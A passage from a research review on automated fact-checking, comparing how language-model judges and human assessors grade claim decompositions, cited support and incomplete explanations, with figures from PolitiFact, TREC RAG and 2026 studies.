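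Chen and colleagues sorted 285 questions from 100 claims and report an average of 2.15 literal and 1.02 implied questions per claim. These averages look slightly high, since they add up to 3.17 questions per claim and 285 questions from 100 claims average only 2.85. The published percentages for the four kinds of implied question are consistent with a total of 85 implied questions, or 0.85 per claim.

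| Kind of implied question | Share | Claim | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain knowledge | 38.8% | The stock market crashed when Obama was elected | Did Obama cause the crash? |
| Context | 37.6% | Voting by mail means thousands of people signing ballots all over the place | Does voting by mail carry a greater risk of fraud? |
| Implicit meaning | 16.5% | Pelosi's Tesla purchase | Was it insider trading? |
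| Statistical rigour | 7.1% | No other country has as many gun deaths as the US | Does the US also have the highest rate? |

The researchers then trained T5, a language model with three billion parameters, to write the questions. The better of two versions took the number of questions as input and generated them all at once. On 50 claims, it recovered 74% of the annotators' literal questions and 18% of the implied ones. When the researchers also gave it the justification, these figures rose to 95% and 50%.

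The 18% rests on only seven or eight questions, and a single researcher judged the matches. The model also got no credit for sensible questions that PolitiFact had not addressed, such as whether other states saw a spike after voting. Chen and colleagues don't report how well people do when they see only the claim, so the model may have missed some questions because it is hard to guess which piece of missing context a fact-checker would choose. That difficulty doesn't explain the 50%, because the model was given the fact-checker's reasoning and still missed half of the implied questions.

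Newer models write better questions, but nobody seems to have published a comparable figure for implied ones. A pilot comparison in *Complex Claim Verification with Evidence Retrieved in the Wild* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2023) found GPT-3.5's questions more diverse and comprehensive than T5's. Given a version of the gun-death claim without its justification, GPT-3.5 generated the implied question in the table, which is whether the claim accounts for population size. *If We May De-Presuppose* (2025) reports that generated questions covered about 89% of the sub-claims in a set of Wikipedia claims, but these sub-claims were stated, not implied, and another language model judged the coverage.

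The justification is still useful for writing questions. In *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (2025), a large model writes the questions using the fact-checkers' justification. A smaller model is then trained to produce similar questions from the claim alone, since a new claim has no justification. Another approach is to read some evidence before writing questions, which Chen and colleagues expected to help with questions about context. The model that Roy Dipta and colleagues trained writes one question, answers it from the evidence, and records which sub-claims are still unresolved before choosing the next question.

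### Averaging the answers

Chen and colleagues also tested whether combining the answers reproduces PolitiFact's rating. They used the share rule, which has six equal bands from "pants on fire" (below 1/6) to "true" (5/6 or more). The annotators had supplied the questions and answers, so a verifier's mistakes could not affect the result.

| Method | Macro-F1 | Exact rating correct | Mean error, in ratings |
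|---|---|---|---|
| Share of "yes" answers | 0.30 | 29% | 1.05 |
| Same, without irrelevant questions | 0.46 | 45% | 0.73 |
| Random guess | 0.16 | 18% | 1.68 |
| Most frequent rating every time | 0.06 | 23% | 1.31 |

The rule is off by about one rating on average, for example "mostly true" instead of "true". It gets the exact rating only slightly more often than a system that always gives the same answer. (The sample was probably larger than the 50 claims the researchers mention, since no whole number of claims out of 50 gives 29% or 45%.)

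For the second row, one of the researchers removed irrelevant questions by hand, so those scores are an upper bound. The researcher removed only about one question in ten, which shows how sensitive the average is to a few questions. A claim with three questions can score only 0, ⅓, ⅔ or 1. Changing one answer moves the claim by two ratings, except between ⅔ ("mostly true") and 1 ("true"), where it moves by one. Such a claim can never be rated "false" or "half true". A claim needs at least five questions before all six ratings are possible, and these claims had about three.

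The rule also gives every question the same weight. The claim about Obama and the stock market has two "yes" answers and two "no" answers, which makes it "half true" under the rule. PolitiFact rated it one step lower, at "barely true", the rating it now calls "mostly false". The fact-checkers presumably cared more about whether Obama caused the crash than about whether each figure was right.

A "yes" can count against the claim. Roy said that Wisconsin had *not* had a spike, but the annotators asked whether it had one, whether the spike was related to voting, and whether any cases were linked to the election. If all three answers are "no", Roy was right, but the rule rates his claim "pants on fire". The rule also treats "unknown" as "no", so the Tesla post scores 0 out of 3 and is rated "pants on fire", although PolitiFact's ruling uses the wording of "mostly false".

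Altoe, Pinto and Pinto, in *Explainable Automatic Fact-Checking for Journalists Augmentation in the Wild*, track the direction of the answers by having GPT-4o write five questions on the assumption that the claim is true and five on the assumption that it is false. A "yes" in the first group supports the claim, and a "yes" in the second counts against it. A trained classifier then predicts the rating from the number of "yes", "no" and "unverified" answers in each group. This solves Roy's problem but not Obama's, because the counts don't distinguish central questions from minor ones.

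### Looking for the answers on the web

The 2022 experiments took the answers from PolitiFact. In their follow-up, Chen and colleagues searched the open web for evidence, as a verifier would for a new claim, but excluded fact-checking sites and any page published after the claim. GPT-3.5 wrote ten questions per claim, a search engine looked for pages on each question, and GPT-3.5 summarised the most relevant passages. A smaller model, trained on the dataset's ratings, then rated the claim.

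| What the rating model read | Exact rating correct | Within one rating |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 25.5% | 68.0% |
| Claim and restricted web evidence | 33.0% | 74.5% |
| Claim and web evidence without these restrictions | 49.0% | 86.0% |
| Claim and PolitiFact's justification | 57.5% | 93.0% |

Most of the benefit of an unrestricted search came from fact-checks that other organisations published after the claim, which a rumour verifier would not have in the first hours of a story. The questions did help the search. When the researchers searched with the claim itself instead, accuracy fell to 24.5%, no better than with no evidence. This result does not show whether splitting claims makes verdicts more accurate in general.

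The researchers also asked people to answer the original annotators' questions from the summaries. Of 161 questions on 50 claims, 43% were answerable, 21% partly answerable and 36% unanswerable. For 36 of the 50 claims, at least one question was unanswerable, so searches usually found only partial support. A simpler summarising prompt left only 30% of questions unanswerable, but its summaries were less faithful to their sources (66% were fully accurate, against 83%). The researchers suspect that the extra answers came from invented details. An evaluator that rewards completeness without checking the sources would rate these less accurate summaries higher.

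These models are now old, and their scores matter mainly as a baseline for later work. Altoe and colleagues report that their system, which searches the web, comes within one rating on 80% of the same test claims. They present this as a 12-point improvement on the follow-up's 68%, but that score belongs to a model that read only the claim. The fair comparison is with 74.5%, or with the 76.5% that the follow-up reached using a better summarising prompt. Counting answers within one rating as correct is also lenient. On the mix of ratings in Altoe and colleagues' training data, a system that always answered "half true" would score 61%.

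### Claims that mislead although every part is true

In the example that opens the 2022 study, Biden quoted statistics that were each correct but came from different periods, so they were not directly comparable. PolitiFact rated the claim "half true". Both the strict rule and the share rule would rate it true if applied to the individual statistics.

PolitiFact rates claims on what they leave out as well as what they get wrong. According to the definitions in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025), a "true" statement must be accurate with nothing significant missing, while a "half true" statement may leave out important details or take things out of context. A verifier that checks only what a claim states cannot apply these definitions.

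In *The Missing Parts*, Tang, Wang and Tung (2025) used about 15,000 PolitiFact claims to measure how often this matters. They merged "mostly true" and "half true" into one category of half-truths. A verifier that splits claims into sub-claims found 37.9% of the half-truths in their test set. It missed the claim that utility bills are higher under the Obama economy, and labelled it true because bills had risen.

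The researchers then added a second check, which separates the evidence a claim presents from the evidence it leaves out and infers the message the claim is meant to convey. It then lists the assumptions behind that message and tests whether the message would still hold if each were false. For the utility claim, the inferred message was that Obama's policies were to blame. The omitted evidence included a faster rise in rates under Bush, so the system changed its verdict to "half true".

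With this check, the share of half-truths found rose to 66.8%. Precision barely changed, from 53.7% to 55.3%, so nearly half of the claims labelled half-truths still belonged in another category. A plain prompt to reason step by step found 63.8% without splitting claims, but it ran on a different model and raised more false alarms, so the low share found before the check is not good evidence against splitting.

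Omissions are harder to spot when a system must find the evidence itself. A later study of the same claims, *Debating the Unspoken* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), gave GPT-4o-mini either all of the fact-checkers' evidence or passages retrieved from a collection of about 42,000 documents. Its F1 on half-truths was 0.51 with the full evidence and 0.42 with the retrieved passages. These scores rose to 0.61 and 0.57 when one copy of the model argued for the claim, another looked for missing context and a third decided. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) reports that open models which handle both images and text often missed misleading omissions in news previews even when they had the full context, because they failed to compare the two.

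An evaluator can make the same mistake when it grades explanations. An explanation that confirms utility bills rose under Obama covers every stated part of the claim but still misleads the reader. The opposite risk arises with the Tesla post, where PolitiFact's justification answers the insider-trading question but, according to the annotator, neither of the literal questions. An evaluator that required an answer to every stated part would reject this explanation, even though a professional fact-checker wrote it.

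Adding implied questions to the evaluator's checklist would help in both cases, but the list needs a limit, because a critic can always find something else that a claim leaves out. Chen and colleagues offer a workable rule, which is to include a question only if its answer would change a reader's belief in the claim. This would add nothing for many breaking-news rumours, since a report that a station has closed implies little beyond the closure. For a rumour about a politician's share purchases, the test's designer should write down the implied questions before grading starts, so that the evaluator and the human assessors use the same list.

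## GPT-4o and human assessors grading partial support

ChatGPT had no suitable grade for an explanation that covered only part of a rumour. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, compared GPT-4o's grades with those of human assessors on a three-grade scale that included "partial support". GPT-4o was still more generous than the assessors, but another person who re-examined a sample of the disagreements agreed with GPT-4o more often than with the first assessor.

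### Three grades for a cited passage

The material came from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an annual comparison of search systems supported by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Research teams entered systems that find web passages on a question and write an answer with citations for its sentences. The open-ended questions came from Bing's search logs and covered topics such as how Taylor Swift's age affects her relationships. NIST's assessors graded answers from 45 systems to 36 questions. Because the budget was limited, they checked only the first passage cited for each sentence.

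An assessor reads one sentence and one passage, then chooses a grade. "Full support" means the passage supports all the information in the sentence, "partial support" means it supports only some, and "no support" means the passage is irrelevant and supports none.

GPT-4o assigned one of the same three grades. Its prompt included a warning that fluent sentences can contain slight inaccuracies, along with instructions to check all the information and use its best judgement if unsure. A suggested test was whether the sentence would be accurate with "according to the citation" in front of it. GPT-4o returned only a grade, so its output doesn't show which part of a sentence it judged unsupported.

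Thakur and colleagues scored systems by giving 1 point for full support, ½ for partial support and 0 for none. Weighted precision averages the points over the citations checked, and weighted recall averages them over all sentences, counting any sentence without a citation as 0. Suppose an answer has one fully supported sentence, one partially supported sentence and one without a citation. Its weighted precision is 1.5 / 2 = 0.75 and its weighted recall is 1.5 / 3 = 0.5.

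Half credit is a coarse version of the share rule, since a sentence with one supported fact out of four earns as much as a sentence with three. The scale also has no grade for contradiction. If a sentence reports that a fire closed the central station and killed two people, and the passage confirms the closure, the sentence earns ½ whether the passage states that nobody died or does not mention casualties. Under the strict rule, the claim would be false in the first case and unverified in the second.

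### Where GPT-4o was more generous

For 22 of the questions, the assessors graded from scratch. For the other 14, they saw GPT-4o's grade and could correct it. The table covers the 6,742 sentence-passage pairs that they graded from scratch and shows each combination of grades as a share of all pairs.

| Assessor's grade | GPT-4o: full | GPT-4o: partial | GPT-4o: none | Total pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
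| Full | 30% | 9% | 2% | 2,752 |
| Partial | 10% | 12% | 3% | 1,652 |
| None | 6% | 15% | 14% | 2,338 |
| Total pairs | 3,110 | 2,421 | 1,211 | 6,742 |

GPT-4o and the assessors gave the same grade 56% of the time, for a Cohen's kappa of about 0.33. GPT-4o answered "no support" about half as often as the assessors. When they differed, GPT-4o gave the higher grade about 70% of the time. With half credit for partial support, GPT-4o's grades average 0.64 and the assessors' average 0.53.

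GPT-4o was more generous than the assessors mostly at the bottom of the scale, where it often found partial support and they found none. The boundary between partial and full support matters more for complex claims, and disagreements there were nearly balanced. GPT-4o answered "full" and the assessor "partial" on 10% of pairs, and the reverse happened on 9%.

Even so, GPT-4o gave "full support" to about 40% of the sentences that the assessors considered partially supported. A middle grade therefore doesn't stop a model from accepting partial support as full. But GPT-4o also withheld "full support" from about a quarter of the sentences that the assessors considered fully supported, so it wasn't simply too lenient on this question.

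Exact agreement rose to 72% when the assessors could see GPT-4o's grade. Some may have noticed support they would otherwise have missed, while others may have deferred to the model. The two conditions also used different questions, so seeing the grade may not explain the whole increase. Thakur and colleagues suggest that assessors overruled GPT-4o mainly on obvious mistakes, which fits the figures. Cases where GPT-4o answered "full" and the assessor "none" stayed at about 6%, while cases of "partial" against "none" fell from 15% to about 8%. Agreement with assessors who have seen GPT-4o's grade is therefore a poor measure of the model's accuracy.

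### Why the rankings agree

GPT-4o's grades and the assessors' grades ranked the 45 systems in much the same order. Thakur and colleagues measured this agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of system pairs that the two graders order the same way minus the share they order differently, and ranges from −1 to 1. All their values were above 0.79, so the graders agreed on the order of roughly nine pairs in ten.

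A ranking can be accurate despite many wrong grades, for two reasons. If an evaluator inflates every system's score by the same amount, the order stays the same. Other errors tend to cancel out over many sentences. On a single pair, the gap between GPT-4o's score and the assessor's has a standard deviation of about 0.39. The average system had about 150 graded pairs, so if the errors are independent, the gap in its average score should vary by about 0.39 / √150 = 0.03 around the common shift. The assessors' precision scores for the systems ran from 0.08 to 0.79, so an error of 0.03 mostly reorders systems with similar scores. Both graders ranked the same four systems highest, but in a different order.

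The largest mismatch between GPT-4o and the assessors probably comes from missing answers rather than differences in judgement. One system came 19th on GPT-4o's grades and last on the assessors'. In the score tables, its answers average 14 sentences under GPT-4o's grading but fewer than 2 under the assessors'. The assessors' score therefore seems to be based on a handful of answers, with the missing ones counted as zero.

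Rankings are less reliable when the systems are of similar quality. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik et al., 2026) compared a model judge's scores for long research reports with experts' preferences between the reports. The judge and the experts agreed on the better report, or on a tie, 84% of the time when the two systems differed greatly in quality, but only 43% of the time for the two best systems. A developer can use GPT-4o's grades to tell a good system from a poor one, but a user checking whether one rumour has been settled depends on a single grade.

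### Sentences with several facts

Thakur and colleagues did not break down the results by the number of facts in a sentence, but their review of individual errors includes one that can occur only when a sentence has several facts. GPT-4o sometimes failed to check the whole sentence, especially the end, and answered "full support". It also confused related terms, such as police and security specialists, and sometimes answered "partial support" when a passage shared a sentence's theme but supported none of it.

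The human assessors made similar mistakes. They overlooked statements in the middle or at the end of a passage, and occasionally graded a sentence as fully supported when the passage did not support it. Thakur and colleagues suspect that the assessors relied on their own knowledge in those cases. One answer stated that Taylor Swift and the singer Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, and that the romance was age-appropriate. The cited passage says this, but the assessor answered "no support".

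In another example, the text under review states that an age difference contributed to Swift's breakup with the actor Jake Gyllenhaal, that he was not ready to commit, and that her relationships with people closer to her age, such as Jonas, went more smoothly. The printed passage covers only Gyllenhaal, and mentions the age difference but not his reluctance to commit. The human assessor answered "full support", apparently accepting an incomplete source. GPT-4o answered "partial support", which fits what the passage leaves out.

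Thakur and colleagues mark two of GPT-4o's "partial" grades as mistakes, but both grades are defensible. One is for a sentence saying that *some partners* reportedly took advantage of Swift's naivety, when the passage mentions only the musician John Mayer. The other is for a sentence calling her relationship with the actor Taylor Lautner *controversial*. The passage's writer disapproves of the relationship and suggests that it may have been illegal in many states, but doesn't report any controversy. In both cases, an assessor would answer "full" if they required support only for the main point, and "partial" if they checked every word.

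### When the human grade may be wrong

Thakur and colleagues randomly drew 15 disagreements between GPT-4o and the human assessors from each question, 537 pairs in total. Another person then graded the pairs from scratch to find out which grade was right.

| How the first assessor graded | Same grade as GPT-4o | Same grade as first assessor | Kappa with GPT-4o | Kappa with first assessor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
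| From scratch | 51% | 31% | 0.29 | −0.03 |
| After seeing GPT-4o's grade | 52% | 37% | 0.27 | 0.07 |

The second row casts more doubt on the assessors' judgment because they had seen GPT-4o's grade before overruling it, and the independent assessor still agreed with GPT-4o more often than with them.

The kappas are low partly because the researchers chose only pairs that GPT-4o and the first assessor had graded differently. The independent assessor could therefore match at most one of the two graders on each pair. The kappas show which grader was closer to the independent assessor, not how often two people would agree on an ordinary pair.

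We can roughly estimate overall accuracy by assuming that the independent assessor was always right, and that GPT-4o and the first assessor were right whenever they agreed. In the from-scratch condition, GPT-4o would then be right on 56% + 0.51 × 44% = 78% of pairs, and the first assessors on 70%. The second assumption inflates both figures because it ignores any mistakes they shared.

The first assumption is also doubtful, because the independent assessor was one person, who disagreed with both earlier graders on 18% of the from-scratch sample. Across the 537 pairs, the first assessors answered "no support" 47% of the time, GPT-4o answered "partial support" about half the time, and the independent assessor answered "full support" 50% of the time. Some of their disagreements may therefore reflect different thresholds rather than misreadings. If the independent assessor was too lenient, agreement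 with that person makes GPT-4o look better than it was.

Thakur and colleagues also had a second model, Llama 3.1 405B, grade the sample. In the from-scratch condition, its kappa was 0.60 with GPT-4o and −0.20 with the assessors. The agreement between the two models adds little support for GPT-4o's grades, because the models may share tendencies. Both answered "partial support" about half the time.

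Despite these doubts, it is no longer safe to assume that the model is wrong whenever it disagrees with an assessor. Suppose 60 of 100 sentences are fully supported, but an assessor overlooks the support for 10 of them. The assessor will mark those 10 as unsupported, along with the other 40. A perfect evaluator would pass 10 of those 50 and appear to have a false-positive rate of 20%. The same problem could inflate ChatGPT's false-positive rate on Twitter rumours, although ChatGPT also passed many explanations that both annotators had rejected.

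A better check would have a second person grade the disputed items without seeing either earlier grade. That person should also grade some items that the model and the first assessor agreed on, because shared mistakes would otherwise go unnoticed.

### Citation audits with newer judges

TREC kept the three grades and the half credit for its 2025 edition but replaced GPT-4o with GPT-OSS 120B, a model with downloadable weights. In *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) again found close agreement with assessors on the ranking of systems and more variation on individual questions. A separate score in the evaluation measures whether an answer contains the essential facts and gives no credit for a fact the answer only partially supports.

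Other audits compared newer judges with people on individual claims. Hwang and colleagues, who also compared preferences, did so for citations in research reports. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, checked whether quotations from medical guidelines supported the claims attached to them. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2026), in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, checked claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro attributed to YouTube videos. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) used a judge for five classification tasks in an audit of citations by models that search the web.

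| Audit | Judge | Human reference | Agreement with judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hwang and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15 researchers, 80 claims | 69% |
| Zhang and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2 annotators, 70 claims each | 89% and 91% (kappa 0.81 and 0.86) |
| Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello | Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 Fast | 2 annotators, about 100 claims each | 80% to 95% |
| *Verified Misguidance* | GPT-4o mini | Majority of 3 annotators, 200 items per task | Kappa 0.79 to 0.88 |

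The age of the judge model does not fully explain these results. GPT-4o mini is a smaller relative of GPT-4o, yet it reached a much higher kappa than GPT-4o did at TREC. The tasks differ, but the reference labels probably matter too. A majority vote among three annotators can correct one person's oversight, and these three agreed closely with one another.

Hwang and colleagues also found that Gemini was more lenient than human researchers. They told the researchers to mark a claim as fully supported only if the sources supported every aspect of it. In 85% of the disagreements, Gemini accepted a claim that a researcher had rejected. Some of the disagreement came from one system, Elicit, whose claims the researchers often found confusing. Excluding Elicit raised agreement to 75%.

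In the medical audit, the errors went in the opposite direction. Both annotators accepted all 30 of the claims that DeepSeek had graded as fully supported, and in every disagreement DeepSeek gave the lower grade. This may be partly because Zhang and colleagues told it to choose the lower of two grades when it could not decide between them, whereas GPT-4o at TREC had to rely on its best judgement. However, they did not test DeepSeek without this rule, and both annotators were co-authors. With only 30 claims, a false-positive rate of nearly 10% could also have gone unnoticed.

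Their scale has a fourth grade for contradiction, which is separate from missing support and overrides the other grades. If a quotation contradicts even one point, the whole claim counts as contradicted. The passage reporting that the station closed but nobody died would therefore earn no credit, as it would under the strict rule.

How an audit counts partial support can matter more than small differences between judges. DeepSeek graded 38% of Claude Opus 5's claims as fully supported by the accompanying quotations and 99.7% as at least partially supported. Giving half credit for partial support would produce a score of 69%. A typical partially supported claim recommends low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy, but its quotation recommends the aspirin without mentioning the week. Quotations fully supported 59% of Claude Opus 5's claims of under 25 words, but only 28% of those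 with 35 words or more.

The video audit has no partial grade. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello tell the judges to mark a claim as unsupported if it exaggerates the video or adds a specific detail that the video lacks, but to accept a claim that accurately summarises the video's topic, action or prediction. Both instructions apply to a claim with the right gist and an invented number. GPT-5.2 was much stricter than the other judges. It marked 12% to 19% of claims as unsupported, depending on the subject, while Gemini and Grok marked 4% to 7%. GPT-5.2 objected mostly to exaggeration, and the other two objected mostly to details missing from the video. One video explained that a nail disorder becomes less *frequent* from the thumb to the other fingers, but the claim stated that it becomes less *severe*. Gemini called the claim overstated, GPT-5.2 called it unverifiable, and Grok accepted it.

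## Newer judges and incomplete explanations

Two experiments from 2026 show how stronger models grade explanations that leave something out. In the first, a recent OpenAI model, GPT-6 Luna, rarely flagged the omission when asked whether an explanation was correct, but nearly always flagged it when asked whether acting on the explanation would work. In the second, judges accepted an incomplete proof, apparently because they supplied the missing rule themselves. Neither experiment used rumours, so the findings apply only partly to rumour verification.

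### Two reasons for one refusal

Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, studied explanations of refused requests. In one example, a family applying for public housing in the United States has assets above the $100,000 limit and also owns a home they could live in. Either fact alone rules them out. Gemma-4-12B, a small open model, explained that the family's assets were over the limit and cited the right regulation. The explanation is true, but if the family brought its assets under the limit and reapplied, the agency would refuse them again because of the home.

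Arunkumar V turned seven sets of rules into programs. Some rules covered US benefits such as food assistance and student aid, and others covered access to computer systems. Twenty models then wrote explanations of refusals. Another model extracted the facts each explanation gave as reasons, and the program tested whether any change to those facts would lead to approval without altering what the person was asking for.

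Here, a reason is a set of facts that is enough to cause a refusal. To win approval, a person has to undo every reason, so an explanation passes the test only if it cites at least one changeable fact from each. The family's two reasons have no fact in common, so a passing explanation must mention both the assets and the home. In six of the seven rule systems, naming a single reason was enough to pass in at most 5% of the refusals that had several.

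The test is exact once the facts have been extracted, and the extraction seems reliable. The author's own labels gave the same result for 95% of 200 explanations. The test also has a low bar for passing, because an explanation can pass without specifying which change the person should make.

### Three judges, three questions

Arunkumar V then gave three language models the rules, the case and one explanation, and asked them to rate three things from 1 to 5: whether the stated reasons were true of the case, whether the request would succeed if the person changed every fact named as a reason and nothing else, and how good the explanation was overall for the person refused. Each model rated 2,800 explanations of refusals that had several reasons.

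The results are AUROC scores (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen explanation that passes the exact test higher than a randomly chosen one that fails, with ties counted as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every passing explanation is rated above every failing one. AUROC measures only how well the ratings rank explanations, so a developer would still have to decide which ratings count as a pass.

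| Judge | Rated 4 or 5 for correctness | AUROC: correctness | AUROC: would acting on it work? | AUROC: overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 84% | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87% | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89% | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.84 |

The high correctness ratings may be justified, because most of the explanations did name a true reason. But they make correctness a poor filter. Judging by the averages for the 20 models, about 36% of the explanations failed the exact test. GPT-6 Luna rated only 16% of explanations 3 or lower for correctness. Even if all of those had failed the test, more than half of the failing explanations would still have scored 4 or 5.

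A stronger judge would not solve this. Arunkumar V also had a program check whether each explanation named a reason that really applied. On the smaller open models' explanations, the check had an AUROC of 0.93 for refusals with one reason and 0.49 for refusals with several. Even a check carried out by a program can therefore work well on simple cases but do no better than chance on complex ones.

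### Why the question matters so much

A judge can rate an explanation's correctness by comparing each stated reason with the case. For the housing explanation, it confirms that the assets are over the limit and never has to consider the home. To predict the outcome if the assets were under the limit, it has to apply all the rules again, including the one under which the home blocks the application. Omitting the home from the explanation therefore changes the prediction but not the correctness rating. The four-option prompt used on Twitter rumours in 2024 was closer to a correctness rating, since it asked what an explanation confirmed.

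The overall-quality rating did almost as well as the outcome rating, apparently in part because the outcome question came first. When GPT-6 Luna rated 700 of the explanations again with one question per call, its AUROC for quality fell from 0.94 to 0.89, while its AUROC for the outcome stayed at about 0.97. Even when asked alone, the quality question did far better than the correctness question, perhaps because it mentioned the person who had been refused.

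Asking the judges about the outcome instead of correctness raised the AUROC by 0.35 for GPT-6 Luna and Gemma-4-31B, but by only 0.11 for Qwen3.8-27B. Qwen probably gained less because the outcome question is harder, and a judge that can't work through all the rules benefits little from being asked to. Qwen's own explanations also passed the exact test least often, at 77%, compared with 92% for GPT-6 Luna and 97% for Gemma.

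This doesn't explain why Qwen's quality ratings, at 0.84, were better than its answers to the outcome question. Qwen may have rated thorough explanations higher. Explanations that cite more facts pass more often, and counting the facts alone gives an AUROC of 0.75. With only three judges, it is hard to say how capable a model must be before the outcome question becomes useful, so a developer should first try the question on cases with known answers.

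Telling a judge to check for completeness does not ensure that it will detect incomplete explanations. *RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language-model judges on justifications of decisions under written rules, such as contract terms. The judges' instructions required a justification to state every necessary ground. Among justifications of correct decisions, the best judge separated complete from incomplete ones with an AUROC of only 0.57, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.56. Llama 3.1 70B accepted about 90% of the incomplete justifications.

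Part of the difference from Arunkumar V's result may arise because Zhao and colleagues count a justification as incomplete if it omits a required ground, even when another ground already determines the decision. Their automatic labels also matched the combined judgement of three experts only 87% of the time, which limits how well any judge could score. But the labels did contain a learnable signal, since a model trained on them reached 0.69. It may be easier for a judge to predict one outcome than to confirm that an explanation covers every item on a long list of requirements.

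### What carries over to rumours

A refusal resembles a false complex claim. "This family is eligible" is false if the family fails any one condition, so under the strict rule, failing the asset condition is enough to make the claim false. Gemma's explanation would therefore count as informative by the standard that Bilal and colleagues used. The explanation is still inadequate because the family needs to know more than the verdict. The main risk with rumours is a different mistake, in which a judge treats support for one part as proof of the whole.

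The judges also had all the relevant rules and facts, so they could work out the right answer. Someone checking a rumour in its first hours may have no evidence on some parts of it. For both reasons, the AUROC values are weak evidence of how well GPT-6 Luna would grade explanations of rumours.

The effect of the wording is more likely to carry over to rumour verification. A comparable question for rumours would be, "Could any part of the claim still be false if everything in the explanation were true?" The answer is yes for an explanation that confirms the central station closed but does not mention the two deaths. Arunkumar V did not test this wording, and a weak judge might answer the question wrongly.

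### Judges that supply the missing rule

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LogicGraph*, built 900 logic puzzles, each with a list of facts and rules and several valid proofs of the same conclusion. Their grading system uses a language model to translate each step of a proof into formal notation, and a theorem prover, Prover9, to test whether the step follows from the premises it cites. *LogicGraph* compares this system with language models that judged the proofs directly.

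In one puzzle, Rule 5 states that if "Operational" and "Dispensers" are both true, then "Controlled" is true. (The words are short labels for longer statements.) A correct proof cites the two statements and Rule 5. A second proof, written by the model QwQ-32B, has this step:

- Cited premises: Operational (from step 1) and Dispensers (fact 2)
- Conclusion: Controlled

The cited premises include no rule connecting them to the conclusion, so the step is invalid as written. Prover9 rejected it, but the language-model judges accepted it. Wu and colleagues suggest that the judges supplied the missing rule from the context or their own knowledge, and call this gap-filling.

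The conclusion is true in the puzzle because Rule 5 is a given premise. But a lenient judge that treats the omission as a missing citation and fills the gap is grading the argument it can reconstruct, which may be better than the one written.

Wu and colleagues write that such errors occur frequently but give no rate, though they do report how often each judge agreed with human experts on the validity of single steps and whole proofs. On whole proofs, agreement was 71% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and 84% for both its reasoning version and Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 95% for the best version of the system with the theorem prover. The disagreements also include the opposite mistake, in which DeepSeek rejected a valid step that combined three premises: one of two things is true, the first leads to a certain result, and the second leads to the same result.

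Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, reports a rate for a similar mistake. Madiraju deleted a necessary step from worked solutions to school mathematics problems, and four small and medium-sized judges still passed between 78% and 99% of the solutions. Some of these passes are defensible, because the judges had to say whether the answer followed, not whether every step was present. One judge also answered "valid" to almost everything.

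An evaluator of rumours could fill gaps in the same way. If its prompt includes the verifier's evidence, it may use a fact from there that the explanation leaves out. It may also use facts learned in training, a particular risk with old collections. Recent models were probably trained on many reports of the Germanwings crash, so one might pass an explanation that omits the number of people on board because it learned the figure in training. Using very recent or invented rumours would reduce this risk.

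### Is absence the problem?

Both experiments fit the hypothesis that judges give credit for plausible content and do not check for omissions. Three findings would count against it. If judges missed false additions as often as omissions, they would simply be lenient. If a plain request to check for completeness solved the problem, that would point to unclear instructions. If people overlooked omissions in the same selective way, the difficulty would lie in the task rather than the models.

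Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, come closest to testing all three. They made flawed copies of clinical notes based on consultation transcripts, removing a fact in 293 copies and adding or altering one in 202. They then compared a judge's scores for each flawed copy and its correct version. Across eight ways of prompting a GPT-family model, the judge ranked the correct version higher for 79% to 94% of the additions and alterations, but for only 50% to 63% of the omissions (ties count as half). A Gemini-family model showed the same pattern.

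Asking about completeness mostly made the judges flag more notes, whether or not anything was missing. With one yes-or-no prompt, the judge flagged 40% of notes with omissions, up from 10%, but it also flagged 32% of correct notes, up from 9%. Listing the facts in the transcript first and then checking the note for each one worked better. On 131 omissions held out for a final test, this method ranked 79% of pairs correctly, compared with 53% to 65% for the best of the ordinary prompts. Fox and colleagues argue that a list gives a model something to check, which an open question about what is missing does not.

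The evidence on people is weaker because Fox and colleagues did not test human reviewers. They cite a study of a different task, in which physicians caught omissions and factual errors in draft patient messages at about the same rate, roughly a quarter to a third of each. The eight prompts also ran without extended reasoning, so the same models might do better with it.

Other results fit the hypothesis less well. The smallest judge in Madiraju's experiment flagged deleted steps and invented facts about equally often (22% and 21%), which suggests general weakness. Only the largest judge showed a clear difference, flagging 5% of deleted steps and 29% of invented facts. When GPT-4o and human assessors disagreed over whether support was partial or full, neither was much more generous than the other. GPT-6 Luna's AUROC of 0.97 shows that a strong judge can take account of missing information when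 the question depends on it. The hypothesis seems to hold mainly for open-ended grading, and less so when a judge has a definite list to check or an outcome to predict.

To test this directly on rumours, a researcher could take explanations that settle every part of a complex claim and make two altered copies of each, one omitting the evidence on one part and the other misstating it. If a judge passed both kinds of copy equally often, omission would not explain its errors. If it passed mainly the copies with omissions, and human assessors with the same instructions rejected them, the result would strongly support the hypothesis.

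## Judges offered a verdict for mixed evidence

Language models often pick a side even when they are allowed to answer that the evidence is mixed. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Haoran Xu gave models fact-checked claims with evidence on both sides and told them in detail when to answer "conflicting". Four recent models still answered "supports" or "refutes" for 21% to 48% of these claims. In a separate study of scientific claims, a small model made the opposite mistake and answered "not enough evidence" for a third of the supported claims.

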